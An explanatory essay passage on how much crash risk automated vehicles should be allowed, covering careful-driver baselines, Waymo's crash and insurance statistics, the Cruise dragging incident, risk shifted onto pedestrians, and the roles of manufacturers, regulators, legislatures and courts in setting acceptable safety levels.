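The government expects vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers to be as safe as those drivers. That is plausible for speeding or following too closely, which an examiner can observe. The Dutch approval authority is considering a similar test for automated lane keeping, which would use a driver good enough to begin training as a driving examiner as the reference. But a car that drives smoothly and fails to detect one pedestrian in 10,000 would probably pass any such test. Examiners can infer a lot from half an hour with a learner because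 people who drive smoothly and look ahead rarely fail to see someone standing in front of them, whereas a neural network that drives just as smoothly may fail to detect that person.

Principle 10 does narrow the choice of baseline. Comparisons with people should use unimpaired, undistracted drivers who obey the rules, in similar places and circumstances. A manufacturer that presents crash statistics in Britain would therefore need a baseline closer to the second or third row of the table than to the first.

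### What Waymo's crash record shows

The best evidence that an automated fleet can be safer than human drivers comes from Waymo. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the company published a comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covering 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver up to January 2025. The UK government cites its main results. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than the human benchmark, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. For cyclists and motorcyclists, the reduction was 82%.

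The cars had two serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 13, but the estimated reduction is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 99%. Even a 39% reduction would be a large improvement. The estimate for injury crashes between vehicles at junctions is more precise, a 96% reduction with an interval from 87% to 99%, because human drivers have many more of these crashes.

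To make the comparison as fair as they reasonably could, the researchers used human crash rates from the cities where Waymo operates, left out motorways, and corrected for minor injuries that people never report to the police. They also counted crashes that other drivers caused. But the results apply to one company in a few American cities, and the human benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars.

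In a study of insurance claims with the reinsurer Swiss Re, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the overall driving population over 25.3 million miles. Compared with recent car models, it still had 86% and 90% fewer, so older cars in the benchmark explain little of the difference.

None of this compares Waymo with a careful and competent driver. An earlier Waymo study came closer. It simulated fatal collisions from Arizona using a model of a driver who is never impaired and always watches the road. In 16 cases that required a response to someone else's mistake, the model avoided 10 collisions and Waymo's software avoided 12. This suggests the software is at least competitive with an attentive driver, but a difference of two cases could easily be luck.

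Waymo's crash record covers too few miles to reveal much about deaths. At the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles, and a fleet exactly as deadly would have a 54% chance of causing none. At its October 2025 rate of two million miles a week, Waymo's fleet would take more than two and a half years to cover the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, and any death would increase the distance required. Fewer serious injuries are a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but the ratio of deaths to serious injuries may differ for an automated car, for example if its rare failures happen at high speed.

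### A better average and an avoidable death

Even if a fleet halves the number of deaths, some people will still die because of mistakes that no careful driver would make. The main dispute about acceptable risk is whether the overall reduction excuses those deaths.

Suppose human drivers would kill 100 people over some distance and automated cars would kill 20, five of them because of a software error that any attentive person would have avoided. Keeping the cars off the road until engineers have removed every such error would mean 80 more deaths each time that distance is driven in the meantime. A death caused by a human driver matters just as much as one caused by software. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND estimated in 2017 that allowing automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver would, under most assumptions, save more lives than waiting until they are 75 or 90%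 safer.

This argument is strong when human driving is the only alternative, but a company can usually correct the error, or restrict the function until it does, and keep most of the benefit. In the school-bus case, a good average safety record could justify keeping Waymo's fleet in service, but it did not justify continuing without the pause that the Austin school district had requested.

A driver who runs over a child at a crossing cannot use 30 years without an accident as an excuse. Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen argued in 2024 that a definition of safety should therefore require a computer to avoid negligent driving as well as have a good average safety record. We punish negligent people partly to make others careful. Punishment can also deter a manufacturer, which decides how much to spend on finding its computer's driving errors, even if the computer itself needs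 correcting rather than deterring, as defenders of averages can argue.

A robotaxi fleet's average safety counts for little after a shocking failure, as a Cruise crash in San Francisco showed in 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 6 m. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, partly because officials said the company had withheld video of the dragging.

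The EU regulation combines both kinds of requirement. Besides the comparison with similar services, it requires a vehicle driving at up to 60 km/h to avoid an unobstructed pedestrian crossing at up to 5 km/h. If the pedestrian was hidden, the vehicle must cut its speed by at least 20 km/h before impact. A manufacturer cannot offset a failure in these situations with fewer crashes elsewhere. This is the better arrangement, provided the list of intolerable failures is short enough to test and covers mistakes that careful people actually avoid.

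### Moving risk onto pedestrians

An average can also hide an increase in risk for some groups. Suppose human drivers kill 70 people in cars and 30 on foot, and the automated cars that replace them kill 10 in cars and 40 on foot. Total deaths fall from 100 to 50, so the risk balance is positive, but pedestrians are a third more likely to die than before, and many of them will never have used an automated car.

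Someone who cares only about total deaths would accept cars that save 60 passengers but kill ten more pedestrians, since 50 fewer people die overall. Critics of staged deployment object that bystanders never agreed to the risk, and the same objection applies here. It is most convincing when the manufacturer could have protected the pedestrians without giving up much, for instance by making the cars drive more slowly near them. If no such measure existed, refusing the cars would mean letting 60 more passengers die to spare ten pedestrians, which is also hard to defend.

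European and British rules limit the shifting of risk from one group of people to another but don't forbid it completely. Under the EU regulation, the protection of people outside the vehicle must not be "subordinated" to that of the people inside. One of its braking rules applies this principle to driverless buses with standing passengers. If a car cuts in front of the bus, the rule assumes braking at 2.4 m/s², which is gentle enough to keep the passengers from falling. For a pedestrian or cyclist it assumes 6 m/s², which puts the passengers at risk of a fall. Under Britain's draft, vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". This wording permits some increase, and the draft does not define "disproportionate".

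Waymo's results show no sign of such a shift, since injuries to pedestrians and cyclists fell along with the rest. Smaller groups are much harder to check. If pedestrians account for one road death in five, showing that they are no worse off takes five times the driving distance needed for all road deaths together. No fleet is likely to record enough crashes involving wheelchair users, so regulators would have to rely on tests of how well the cars detect people in wheelchairs.

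### Who sets the level

In most places the manufacturer makes the first decision about how much risk is acceptable. The EU regulation requires it to define the acceptance criteria, and the UN guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs lets it explain how it applies the idea of a competent and careful driver. Manufacturers know most about what their cars can do, but they also save money when the limit is lenient, and the people most exposed to the risk cannot vote them out. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected to this approach in the draft EU regulation, arguing that regulators should set acceptable safety levels and manufacturers should show that they meet them.

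Approval authorities already have a veto. When an authority approves a vehicle under the EU regulation, it accepts the residual risk for entry into service, while the manufacturer remains responsible for safety throughout the system's life. This division is sensible because an authority that took over responsibility would have a reason to defend its own decision after a crash. But an official has less guidance when judging each manufacturer's chosen limit than when applying a public one.

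A legislature has the best claim to decide how much risk the public should bear, because voters can remove it. Britain's Parliament chose the human baseline and required safer roads overall. It did not set a numerical limit on risk, and few politicians would want to defend a law that permits a stated number of deaths. As a practical compromise, the legislature could set the baseline and the limits on shifting risk, and a regulator could turn them into published figures for each kind of road and service. Manufacturers could then object to the figures before designing a car, instead of learning afterwards what an assessor considers acceptable.

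Courts are the last to decide whether a risk was acceptable, and they judge one crash at a time. In many American states, the jury in a design case considers whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury, so the fleet's average risk may hardly matter. In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 death and ordered it to pay about $243 million. The driver, who was using Tesla's level 2 assistance, had reached for a dropped phone and driven through a junction. In the EU, a new product liability directive explicitly covers software and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It allows judges to presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the victim to prove one.

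Lawsuits let injured people be heard, which no approval process does, and can force companies to disclose internal documents. But they come after the harm, many end in confidential settlements, and a jury does not have to explain what level of risk it would have accepted. Under US federal law, meeting a vehicle safety standard does not exempt a manufacturer from liability. Even if a company meets every published threshold, a jury that has heard about a single crash may therefore decide years later that the company should have reduced the risk further.
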